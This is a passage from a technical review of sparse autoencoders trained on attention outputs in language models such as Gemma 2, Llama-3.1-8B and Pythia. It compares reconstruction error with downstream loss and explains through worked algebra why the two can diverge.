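$$U = 1 - (2-\gamma)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat z \cdot z]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_2^2}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the fraction on the right to at most $\gamma$, so

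$$U \ge 1 - (2-\gamma)\,\gamma = (1-\gamma)^2.$$

A $\gamma$ of 0.72 therefore means an uncentred error, and so also an FVU, of at least 7.8%. The true errors may be far above this floor. The floor is practically zero for the Gated dictionaries, whose $\gamma$ is close to 1, but for the standard dictionaries it shows that the sparse ones do not reconstruct $z$ almost perfectly.

### Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and other collections

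Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, measured both FVU and loss increase on $z$. They trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated dictionaries at several sparsity levels on layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, and plotted both measures against L0. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At the attention layers, the JumpReLU dictionaries had the lowest loss increase at a given L0, though across all the sites in the study their lead over TopK was often slight. The plots have no printed values, so small differences between the methods are hard to recover.

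The attention dictionaries were also among the hardest to interpret automatically. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to predict the feature's activations. The predictions were worst at layer 20 and for the dictionaries on $z$. Low fidelity alone would not explain this, since the *Jumping Ahead* experiments pooled dictionaries of very different sparsity when comparing sites.

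Lieberum and colleagues extended the JumpReLU approach to every attention layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They released dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for each of the 2B model's 26 layers, and with about 16,000 and 131,000 for each of the 9B model's 42 layers. Each combination of layer and width comes in several sparsity levels. They computed FVU and loss increase on 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens, and again presented the results as curves. Before training, they rescaled the activations at each site to a mean squared length of one, because raw lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites.

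In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, covering every layer and its sublayers. The dictionaries are of a modified TopK type, and each has about 32,000 or 128,000 features. The attention dictionaries reconstruct $o$, the vector after the output projection, whereas those in Gemma Scope reconstruct $z$. The same FVU can therefore mean different things in the two collections.

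| Collection | Model | Attention site | Features per dictionary | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jumping Ahead* | Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20, 31 | $z$ | 131K | JumpReLU, TopK, Gated |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, all layers | $z$ | 16K, 65K | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, all layers | $z$ | 16K, 131K | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | $o$ | 32K, 128K | Modified TopK |

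Suppose $z$ varies along only two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 1 along each. A dictionary that reproduces the first direction perfectly and misses the second has an FVU of 50%. If $W_O$ doubles the first direction and shrinks the second to a tenth, keeping them perpendicular, their variances become 4 and 0.01. The same reconstruction then has an FVU of about 0.25% when measured on $o$. The loss increase is the same whether FVU is measured on $z$ or $o$, because the residual stream receives the same vector.

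Anyone with a dictionary for $z$ can make the conversion by applying $W_O$ to both $z$ and $\hat z$ and recomputing the error. In Gemma 2, a normalisation step follows $W_O$, so one also has to choose whether to measure the error before or after it. Converting in the other direction is much less reliable because it requires inverting $W_O$, which magnifies errors along the directions that $W_O$ shrinks.

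The nominal number of features can also overstate how many are in use. Wang and colleagues re-evaluated the Llama Scope dictionaries and counted the features that never activated over 10 million tokens. These dead features were most common where the activations occupied relatively few dimensions, which was the case for the attention outputs of all layers and the MLP outputs of the last two. Dictionaries trained on $z$ also have dead features. In the Pythia-2.8B results above, only about 65% of the features in the layer 28 dictionary were alive, or roughly 127,000 of the nominal 196,608.

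Google's newer Gemma Scope 2 collection also includes attention-output dictionaries. Its release for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B model, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, has them at many widths and sparsity levels for four layers, and in a smaller range for every layer. Because many of these dictionaries are trained on the same activations, researchers could rank them by reconstruction error and by downstream loss and compare the rankings without training new ones. They would first need to check whether each dictionary reconstructs $z$ or $o$.

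### Rankings by error and by loss

Within one layer, reconstruction error and downstream loss mostly move together when only the sparsity changes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained ten standard dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma-7B, with L0 ranging from 10.8 to 329.7. As L0 rises, the loss increase falls at every step, from 0.0093 to 0.0010 nats. Shrinkage also eases, with $\gamma$ rising from 0.715 to 0.895 apart from one small reversal. Shrinkage is only part of the reconstruction error, but it is the part with published numbers for this sweep.

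Reconstruction error and downstream loss also move together when something other than sparsity changes. Wang and colleagues varied how they initialised TopK dictionaries for attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B. The normalised squared error and the loss increase both fell as the number of dead features fell. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

These are fairly easy tests, because one dictionary in each comparison is clearly better trained or has many more features. The measures are more likely to disagree when two methods reach similar errors, as Gao and colleagues found for TopK on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. For attention, the curves in *Jumping Ahead* are the closest equivalent, but the conclusion that JumpReLU performs best at these layers is based on the loss increase. Where JumpReLU and TopK are nearly tied, the two measures could rank them differently by a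 margin too small to establish from a plot.

At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Gated dictionary has less shrinkage and a smaller loss increase than a standard one with equal L0, so the measures agree as far as anyone can check. At layer 13, a standard dictionary with a $\gamma$ of 0.721 raises the loss by 0.0055 nats, and a Gated one with a $\gamma$ of 0.992 raises it by 0.0051. The loss is almost the same despite the large difference in shrinkage, even though the Gated dictionary has slightly more active features. But other parts of the Gated dictionary's error could be larger, so these results don't show that reconstruction error and loss rank the two dictionaries differently.

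Shrinkage is also a poor proxy for total error when comparing methods. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on the MLP of a one-layer model by keeping a standard dictionary's directions and learning only a new scale and offset for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but only slightly narrowed the performance gap with Gated dictionaries. They concluded that Gated training also finds better directions. If the same holds for $z$, $\gamma$ misses much of the difference between the two methods.

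There is less reason to expect the rankings to match across layers. The sparse standard dictionaries for layers 6 and 13 of Gemma-7B have nearly the same $\gamma$ (0.720 and 0.721), but the layer 6 dictionary raises the loss ten times as much. Zero ablation raises the loss thirteen times as much at layer 6 as at layer 13, which accounts for the difference even if the two dictionaries reconstruct their activations equally well.

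The clearest reversal is at layer 27 of Gemma-7B. One standard dictionary there has an L0 that rounds to 0.0, meaning fewer than one active feature per twenty tokens. It therefore outputs only its bias on at least 95% of tokens, and its FVU must be close to 1 unless most of the variance sits on the remaining tokens. Yet splicing it in lowers the loss by 0.1135 nats. The Gated dictionary with an L0 of 6.6 almost certainly reconstructs $z$ better but lowers the loss by only 0.0020 nats, so it ranks well below the standard dictionary on loss recovered.

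This reversal comes from a layer that worsens the model's predictions on the evaluation text, so a low loss there does not indicate fidelity. Ranking dictionaries by the absolute change in loss would put the Gated dictionary first. However, the standard dictionary with 9.7 active features, which changes the loss by 0.1455 nats, would still rank below the nearly constant one. Among the three Gated dictionaries for this layer, the sparsest stays closest to the clean loss.

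### Small errors with large losses

None of the published scores above show the most worrying case for attention layers, in which a dictionary reconstructs $z$ almost perfectly but still seriously damages the model's predictions. Excluding layer 27, the worst attention dictionary that Rajamanoharan and colleagues list for Gemma-7B or Pythia-2.8B raises the loss by 0.0563 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 5%. Its uncentred error is at least 7.8%, so its reconstruction is not near-perfect.

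Large loss increases are hard to produce at these sites. Outside layer 27, setting an entire layer's $z$ to zero raises the loss by only 0.006 to 0.19 nats, and a dictionary has to do worse than zeros to exceed that. One dictionary for layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B does, raising the loss by 0.0359 nats compared with 0.0347 for zero ablation. It has only 0.3 active features per token and a $\gamma$ of 0.554, which implies an uncentred error of at least 20%. Reconstruction errors in the residual stream can raise the loss far more. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Gated residual-stream dictionary with 28 active features raises it by 0.25 nats, about seventy times as much as a Gated attention dictionary with 23.

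Attention dictionaries often lose a large share of what their layer contributes. The shortfall is 24% at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and 48% at layer 12 of Pythia-2.8B. At layer 28 of Pythia-2.8B, a standard dictionary with 12.5 active features loses half of the layer's contribution, though this amounts to only 0.0031 nats. That loss still matters to a researcher who wants to know what the layer does, even though it barely affects the rest of the model. The errors of the two Pythia dictionaries are not tiny either, with uncentred values of at least 4.8% and 6.4%.

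The best remaining candidate is the Gated dictionary with 28 active features at layer 13 of Gemma-7B. It loses 36% of the layer's contribution, and its $\gamma$ of 0.992 does not determine how large its error is. It raises the loss by an average of 0.0051 nats, but averages over ordinary text can hide damage to a rare behaviour. If the whole increase fell on 1% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 0.51 nats, enough to cut the typical probability of the right token by 40%.

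## How reconstruction error turns into downstream loss

An error in $z$ passes through the output projection and every later layer before it changes a prediction. These layers amplify errors in some directions and suppress errors in others, so the effect on the loss depends on the error's direction as well as its size. For small errors, a Taylor expansion approximates this effect.

### From the error vector to the loss

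Splicing replaces $z$ by $\hat z = z - \varepsilon$, so the attention output changes by $r = -W_O\,\varepsilon$. Write $L(o)$ for the loss as a function of the attention output. To second order,

$$L(o + r) - L(o) \approx g \cdot r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r = -\,g^\top W_O\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top \left(W_O^\top H\, W_O\right)\varepsilon.$$

The gradient $g$ gives the slope of the loss in each direction, and the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives, which measure curvature. (If the dictionary is active at every position, these vectors join all the positions together, because an error at one position can affect predictions at later ones.)

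Researchers have long used the same expansion to decide which weights they can remove from a network. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) traces it to a 1989 paper by LeCun and colleagues. The expansion is difficult to compute because $H$ has an entry for every pair of coordinates. For a 128-token text in GPT-2 Small, the $z$ of one layer has 98,304 coordinates, so $H$ would have about 9.7 billion entries. Splicing measures the loss increase directly, without this matrix. The formula is useful because it explains why two errors of the same length can increase the loss by different amounts.

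The gradient term can have either sign, but it tends to average out. At the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities, the gradient of the cross-entropy is $p$ minus a vector with a 1 at the actual next token. If that token were a random draw from $p$, the term would average to zero whatever the reconstruction error. On real text, the average can differ from zero, which is one way splicing can lower the loss.

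The KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions has no gradient term at all, because it is at its minimum when nothing changes. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) works this out for a model's final layer. If $\Delta u$ is the change in the logits, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat p) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta u^\top F\,\Delta u, \qquad F = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top.$$

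The matrix $F$, called the Fisher matrix, describes how strongly the probabilities respond to each change in the logits. Wu, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *POEM*, trace the formula back to the attention output. They study a way of speeding up attention by skipping parts of the text, but the algebra is the same for any error in $o$. To first order, $\Delta u = J r$, where the Jacobian $J$ describes how each logit responds to each coordinate of $o$. Substituting $r = -W_O\,\varepsilon$ gives

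$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat p) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top M\,\varepsilon, \qquad M = W_O^\top J^\top F J\, W_O.$$

Squared error is $\varepsilon^\top \varepsilon$. It predicts the divergence for every error only if $M$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means every direction of $z$ matters equally.

Wu and colleagues also show that the divergence is at most a constant times the squared length of $r$, apart from higher-order terms. This bound treats each error as if it pointed in the most sensitive direction, so it can be far above the actual divergence. In their experiment on Qwen3-8B, their method reduced the error in three attention layers by 0.6% to 1.6% compared with a simpler method, but reduced the error in the final logits by about 4%.

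Dictionaries with the same squared error and sparsity can still differ in downstream loss. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and L0 while each preserves something the other distorts. For example, with only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), one dictionary might reproduce the first perfectly and return (0, 0.8) for the second, while another returns (0.8, 0) for the first and reproduces the second perfectly. Both use one feature per activation and make the same squared error, but a later layer that reads only the first coordinate will work perfectly with the first dictionary and less well with the second.

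In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved residual-stream activations increasingly far along fixed directions. The KL divergence typically stayed on a low plateau at first, then rose roughly linearly. A quadratic formula cannot describe the whole of such a curve, so the quadratic approximation is safest for small errors.

In Wang and colleagues' results, reconstruction error and downstream loss are only loosely related. The table shows results for their standard TopK dictionaries, each with 50 active features, in five attention layers.

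| Model and layer | Normalised squared error | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 7 | 0.329 | 0.0054 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 0.213 | 0.0019 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 | 0.312 | 0.0030 |
| Qwen3-8B, 26 | 0.301 | 0.0013 |

The errors at layers 7 and 15 of Llama differ by less than 2%, but the loss increase is 55% larger at layer 15. In Qwen, the error is 4% larger at layer 8 than at layer 26, and the loss increase is more than twice as large. The differences in loss increase must come from the size of each layer's output and from how later layers use it, not from $W_O$, because these dictionaries reconstruct $o$.

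Even within one layer, the added loss does not fall in proportion to the squared error. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of active features at layer 15 from 40 to 80, the squared error fell by 24% and the added loss fell by 35%. The extra features may have recovered directions that affect the loss more than average. Or the added loss may grow faster than the squared error, as it would where an activation leaves a plateau in the loss.

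### What the output projection does to an error

The first cause of unequal damage is $W_O$, which can scale errors from different heads by different amounts. Suppose the variance of $z$ is 20 and two dictionaries each leave an error with an average squared length of 1, so both have an FVU of 5%. The first dictionary's error is entirely in head A, whose block of $W_O$ doubles the length of vectors, and the second dictionary's error is entirely in head B, whose block halves it. In the residual stream, the average squared lengths of the two errors are 4 and 0.25.

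| | Squared error in $z$ | FVU | Scaling by $W_O$ | Squared error in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in head A | 1 | 5% | 2 | 4 |
| Error in head B | 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the later layers had the same curvature of 0.01 in every direction, the first error would raise the loss by 0.02 nats and the second by 0.00125 nats. If they were sixteen times as sensitive to what head B writes, the two errors would raise the loss equally. Measuring the error after $W_O$ would therefore correct for the scaling in this example, but not for differences in how sensitive the later layers are to each error.

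Real blocks stretch some directions within a head's slice and shrink others, so downstream loss also depends on the error's direction within that slice.

In Gemma 2, a normalisation step follows the projection. It divides $o$ by its root mean square, $\operatorname{rms}(o)$, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Leaving those learned numbers aside, a small error $r$ in $o$ becomes approximately

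$$\frac{r - (r \cdot \hat o)\,\hat o}{\operatorname{rms}(o)}, \qquad \hat o = \frac{o}{\|o\|_2}.$$

The subtraction removes the part of the error that points along $o$, so a reconstruction that gets the direction of the attention output right but makes it too short does no harm. The division makes the same error count for more on tokens where the attention output is short. If $\operatorname{rms}(o)$ is 0.5 on one token and 2 on another, the same error has a squared size after normalisation that is sixteen times as large on the first. FVU doesn't account for this difference because it pools the squared errors of all tokens before dividing by the variance. A dictionary for Gemma 2 could have a low FVU because it reconstructs long outputs well, even if it does badly on short ones that matter just as much after normalisation.

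### Errors that do more harm than random ones

One way to find out whether a dictionary's errors fall on sensitive directions is to compare them with random errors of the same length. In the quadratic approximation, a random error does damage in proportion to the average sensitivity over all $d$ dimensions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top M\,\varepsilon\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\varepsilon\|_2^2\;\frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}.$$

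If the dictionary's error does twice as much damage as this, it lies in directions that are twice as sensitive as average.

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced each activation in GPT-2 Small with either its reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, using 2 million tokens of text. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer, and raised cross-entropy loss two to four times as much.

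Gurnee found that the gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one position. The reconstruction did more than twice as much damage as a random error to that token's prediction and, in all but one layer, to the next token's. The gap therefore can't arise only because a dictionary's errors at neighbouring tokens are related and build up, while random errors are independent. He also drew 500 random errors for each of several tokens and found that the gap varied greatly from token to token. Many reconstructions did much more damage than expected from a random error, but many others did about the same amount.

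For dictionaries trained on the concatenated head outputs of GPT-2 Small, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. At most layers, errors in $z$ were somewhat more harmful than random errors, and at the low end of the range they were slightly less harmful. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap because replacing one layer's output changes the model much less than replacing the whole stream. But both errors have the same length, which cancels out of the ratio in the quadratic approximation. The lower ratio could also mean that errors in $z$ are spread more evenly over sensitive and insensitive directions.

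Readers of the post disagreed about what the result meant. One suggested that it might even be evidence in favour of the dictionaries. In this reader's view, later layers read the stream along particular directions and are little affected by small disturbances. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to all of those directions, while an error made of real features is concentrated along a few of them, where it is large enough to affect the later layers. Gurnee replied that if this were true, the reconstructions should consistently fall at the extreme end of the random errors, which did not fit the variation he had seen. Other readers thought the comparison was unfair because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and random errors don't reflect this.

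Lee and Heimersheim tested the second objection. They replaced the random direction with the difference between two other activations, taken either from real text or from a random distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These directions did much more damage than the original random ones. Compared with them, the dictionary's errors no longer looked unusually harmful, though the match varied considerably between layers. At layer 6, the reconstructions had nearly the same KL divergence as the new random errors.

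*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this reading with a different test. It moved activations gradually towards a target and recorded where the model's output changed sharply. The change came at nearly the same place whether the target was a reconstructed activation or the original, with a small systematic shift between the two. Purely random targets gave clearly different results.

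The better baseline explains the gap, but squared error is still a poor guide to loss. Activations vary most in directions to which the model is relatively sensitive, and the dictionary's errors tend to lie in those directions too, so equally large errors in random directions would do less damage. Lee and Heimersheim rule out a special tendency of SAEs to make harmful errors, at least at layer 6. Their experiments were all on the residual stream. For $z$, the excess over purely random errors was already small, so a covariance-matched baseline might well remove or reverse it.

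In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split the errors of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B into a part that a linear map could predict from the activation and a part that it could not. The unpredictable part was harder for a new dictionary to learn and gave less interpretable features. Yet both parts raised the loss in proportion to their size when each was put into the forward pass.

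### Shrunken coefficients

Shrinkage from the L1 penalty is a clear example of an error that isn't random. In the simple case of perpendicular features, the penalty lowers every active coefficient by $\lambda/2$, so the error is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and 20 active features, the shrinkage error has a squared length of 1.25. It lies entirely along features that the dictionary has identified as present. If the model uses those features, it receives a weaker version of each one.

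Gurnee nevertheless ruled out shrinkage as the main cause of the gap in the residual stream. Rescaling the original activation to the length of its reconstruction barely changed the predictions, while rescaling the reconstruction to the original length left the damage in place. This makes sense for the residual stream, because each later layer rescales the stream before using it, which largely undoes a change in length.

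GPT-2 adds an attention layer's output to the residual stream without rescaling it first, so an output that is 20% too short contributes 20% too little. Rescaling the whole stream afterwards cannot restore that output's strength relative to the rest of the stream. In Gurnee's experiment on $z$, the change in length accounted for a larger share of the gap than in the residual stream, although the share varied by layer. In Gemma 2, however, the normalisation after $W_O$ would undo a uniform shrinkage of $o$.

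One commenter pointed out that correcting a vector's length doesn't fully correct its coefficients. Suppose two perpendicular features should have coefficients of 4 and 1, and a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ shrinks them to 3.5 and 0.5. The first loses an eighth of its strength and the second loses half. The best single rescaling gives about 4.06 and 0.58, so the second feature is still far too weak. A behaviour that depends on it could suffer even though the corrected vector has nearly the right length and direction.

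This means that the length test probably understates the effect of shrinkage. There is still good reason to think that other errors matter more. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescaled each feature separately in an MLP dictionary, they closed only a little of the gap to Gated dictionaries. Engels and colleagues checked whether the predictable part of their errors was mostly shrinkage in disguise and found that it was not. (They used TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, which avoid most shrinkage anyway.)

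### Damage on a few tokens

Almost all of an attention head's benefit may come from a small share of tokens. Induction is the standard example, because it can help only when the text repeats something. Induction can also depend heavily on one head. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) used path patching, which removes a head's output and traces the effect along chosen routes through the model, to measure how much each of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M contributes to induction. One head in layer 5 scored 4.00, and the next highest score was 0.89.

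A dictionary could lose such a head's contribution with little increase in squared error. Suppose the variance of $z$ is 20, and on 2% of tokens an induction head writes a vector with a squared length of 10. If the dictionary misses that vector completely, the average squared error rises by 0.2, which adds one percentage point to the FVU.

The effect on the loss could be much more noticeable. Suppose that on these tokens there are two candidates, equally likely without the induction head, and the head raises the logit of the right one by 4. Removing the head then lowers the right token's probability from 98% to 50% and raises the loss on that token by about 0.68 nats. Averaged over all the text, the increase is 0.0135 nats, nearly as much as the 0.0140 nats that zeroing all of layer 13 adds in Gemma-7B.

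The second-order expansion predicts an increase of only 0.21 nats on each of these tokens. When a model is confident, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the logits, so both the gradient and the curvature are small. The expansion therefore misses the effect of a change large enough to make the model lose its confidence. For induction and similar behaviours, splicing is much more reliable than the expansion, and researchers have to look at the relevant tokens separately.

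Evidence from the residual stream suggests that damage is usually more widespread. Gurnee found that the whole distribution of KL divergences was higher for reconstructions than for random errors, so a few extreme tokens could not explain the difference in the averages. Tokens with a large gap between the two at one layer tended to have a large gap at others. The gap did not correlate with how often a token occurred, although rare tokens looked worst in his list of examples. He suspected that the failures had more to do with context.

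A larger dictionary may not reconstruct the difficult tokens much better. Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, at about 60 active features per token. The large dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as the small ones. Across all the dictionaries in their study, a linear function of the activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the squared length of the error. To reduce the effect of position, they left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct and would have lowered the average error.

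### When a few directions hold most of the variance

A low FVU can also hide large errors if most of the variance lies along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied this in ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Some tokens in these models have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. Because of them, the first principal component (the direction with the most variance) accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the total variance.

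If that direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance, the total splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The dictionaries reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. The FVU on everything else was then about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the reported FVU. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component, about 890 times the fraction they missed overall. In GPT-2, they explained 99.6% of the total variance and missed about 14% of the variance outside the first component.

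The hidden error affected the models' predictions. Delisle and Tan removed the first component from the activations, trained new dictionaries on the remainder, and added the component back after reconstruction. At the same sparsity, the new dictionaries did up to 44% less damage to the predictions. They reduced the error outside the first component by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested.

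All of these dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream at the middle of the model. The problem seems much milder for attention outputs. Wang and colleagues found that 74.7% of the singular values of the attention output in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B exceed 1% of the largest one. A principal direction's singular value is proportional to the standard deviation along it, so about 3,060 of the 4,096 directions each have at least a ten-thousandth of the first direction's variance, and together they have at least 0.306 times as much as it does. The first direction can then have at most 77% of the total variance, and the FVU on the rest can be at most 4.3 times the overall FVU.

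This is only an upper limit, and the true factor may be close to 1. But Wang and colleagues excluded activations of extreme length before computing the singular values, so an evaluation that includes them could give a different result. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position in the same model's residual stream, the first component's share fell from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7%, so leaving out the first position doesn't work for every model. Computing the FVU with and without the first component would show the true factor for any particular attention dictionary.

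### Attention errors that may be harmless

So far the causes have mostly made a given error look less harmful than it is. The opposite can also happen, and attention layers are where one would most expect it, because their outputs use relatively few dimensions. Wang and colleagues measured this with the effective rank. It turns the singular values $\sigma_k$ into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

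$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right).$$

The effective rank is 4 when four singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and lower when the four are unequal. The attention output in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B has an effective rank of about 2,523 out of 4,096, or 62%. In GPT-2, the effective rank is 515 out of 768 for the attention output, 703 for the MLP output and 656 for the residual stream. The effective rank was generally around 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and around 90% for MLP outputs and residual streams.

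Part of the reason is the output projection. For a direction $u$ of length one in the residual stream, the variance of the attention output is

$$\operatorname{Var}(u \cdot o) = \|v\|_2^2\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat v \cdot z), \qquad v = W_O^\top u, \quad \hat v = \frac{v}{\|v\|_2}.$$

The first factor depends only on how strongly $W_O$ writes in that direction, and the second on how much the head outputs vary there. Wang and colleagues computed both and concluded that $W_O$ maps the head outputs into a smaller space than the one they already occupy. They suggest this happens because several heads write into overlapping parts of the residual stream.

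Even fewer dimensions matter for the predictions. Wang and colleagues recovered over 99% of the loss with 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions, or about 1,600, whereas they needed 96.9% for the residual stream. An error confined to the other 2,500 or so dimensions of the attention output would therefore barely increase the loss, provided it was no worse than setting them to zero.

However, a dictionary trained on $o$ has little variance to miss in the directions that the activations hardly use, and it doesn't spend much capacity on them either. Wang and colleagues call these directions the dead subspace. They compared it with more than 10,000 live features in a standard TopK dictionary. Only six features had a cosine similarity of 0.1 or more with the subspace, and none reached 0.15.

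Dictionaries trained on $z$ can make larger errors without much effect on downstream loss, because the heads can vary strongly in directions that $W_O$ nearly erases. Such directions should exist, since $W_O$ reduces the effective rank, but the rank alone doesn't show how much of a trained dictionary's error lies along them. Comparing the FVU before and after the projection would show this.

To judge whether the error is harmless, the loss increases in the earlier table need to be compared with the increase from zeroing the whole layer. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, a third of the squared error remains and the loss rises by only 0.0084 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by less than 1%. But if zeroing the whole layer raised the loss by only 0.025 nats, the dictionary would have lost about a third of the layer's contribution, in line with its squared error.

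### Errors shared by SAEs and Lorsa

If dictionary errors come mainly from how SAEs compute their features, a different kind of decomposition should make different errors. He and colleagues compared SAEs with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Each head writes along a single direction, and only a few dozen to a hundred or so are active at each token. An SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct, whereas Lorsa has to predict the attention layer's output from its input, including the movement of information between tokens.

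Despite this difference, the two methods' FVU rose and fell together across the layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, with Lorsa's generally higher. He and colleagues also compared the errors token by token in layers 2, 6 and 10 of Pythia-160M. The sizes of the errors followed similar patterns in a sample of 64 tokens, and their directions agreed to some extent over about 10,000 tokens. The researchers call the correlation "non-trivial" but show it only in plots, without giving a coefficient.

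Some of the agreement in size may arise because a longer attention output leaves more to reconstruct, so any method is likely to make a larger error on it. Dividing each error by the length of the attention output would remove this effect. Agreement in direction is harder to explain. Two random vectors with 768 dimensions, the width of Pythia-160M, typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04. But attention outputs are concentrated in fewer directions, and two unrelated errors would agree more often if both followed the same pattern of variance. The covariance-matched vectors that Lee and Heimersheim used would therefore be a better baseline than random vectors here too.

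He et al. suspect a common cause. Both methods assume that a sum of a few directions can describe an attention output, but part of the output may not have that form. The output might contain extremely rare features, or dense and nonlinear components that no sparse sum captures well. Consistent with this, Engels et al. found that at a fixed L0 in the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew.

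Shared errors would make it harder to check one decomposition against another, because two methods could agree on which features are present and still both miss the same part of a head's output. It would also matter whether the shared error raises the loss much, which the comparison does not measure. One could test this by splicing in only the error component common to both methods and comparing the loss increase with that from a random error of equal length and covariance.

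## How the training target and objective change the gap

A dictionary with few active features has to leave out part of every activation, and its training determines which part. For small errors, training on $z$, on the attention output $o$ or on the model's predictions amounts to minimising a loss of the form $\varepsilon^\top G\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in reconstructing $z$ and the matrix $G$ sets how much an error in each direction counts.

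| What training tries to match | $G$ |
|---|---|
| Concatenated head outputs $z$ | Identity matrix |
| Attention output $o$ | $W_O^\top W_O$ |
| Predictions (KL divergence) | $\tfrac{1}{2}M$ |

$M$ is the matrix from the KL approximation in the previous section. It combines the output projection with the sensitivity of the later layers, and it varies from token to token. The more closely $G$ resembles $M$, the better the training error predicts the damage from splicing.

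### Head outputs or attention output as the target

$z$ and $o$ may contain the same features, but a dictionary of limited size cannot learn all of them, and which ones it learns depends on whether it is trained on $z$ or $o$.

Suppose a dictionary has room for only one of two perpendicular features. Feature A contributes 2 units to the average squared length of $z$ and feature B contributes 1. $W_O$ halves the length of A and doubles the length of B, so they contribute 0.5 and 4 units to $o$. Training on $z$ keeps A and leaves an error of 1 unit out of 3, or 33%. Training on $o$ keeps B and leaves an error of 0.5 units out of 4.5, or 11%. In the residual stream, the dictionary trained on $z$ has an error of 4 units out of 4.5, or 89%. If the later layers were equally sensitive to both directions, splicing in this dictionary would do eight times as much damage as splicing in the one trained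 on $o$.

The targets also differ in how they treat errors in several heads at once. The squared error on $o$ contains products between heads:

$$\|W_O\,\varepsilon\|_2^2 = \sum_h \|W^h_O \varepsilon^h\|_2^2 + \sum_{h \ne g} (W^h_O \varepsilon^h) \cdot (W^g_O \varepsilon^g).$$

If two heads always write opposite vectors, the vectors cancel in $o$. A dictionary trained on $o$ therefore cannot learn them, while one trained on $z$ needs features for both. Omitting the two vectors does not harm the model's predictions, but a researcher studying either head would miss what it does.

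Training on $o$ also removes the head slices that Kissane and colleagues used to see which heads write a feature. Part of this information is still available from the encoder. A feature's coefficient depends on $w_i \cdot o$, which splits into one term per head:

$$w_i \cdot o = \sum_h w_i \cdot W^h_O z^h.$$

He et al. describe this split and extend it to the earlier positions each head read from. The split shows which heads activated the feature on a given token, although the feature's direction no longer belongs to any head.

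A compromise is to let the dictionary reconstruct $z$ but measure its error after the projection, as $\|W_O(z - \hat z)\|_2^2$. Each dictionary direction still divides into one slice per head. However, training would barely constrain the components of those slices that $W_O$ maps nearly to zero, so the slices' lengths would be a less reliable guide to which heads matter.

Training on $o$ corrects only for the projection. Wang and colleagues trained their dictionaries to reconstruct $o$, but two with almost equal reconstruction errors still differed by 55% in the loss they added, as the previous section showed. Removing that difference requires a training loss that depends on the later layers.

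### Training on the model's predictions

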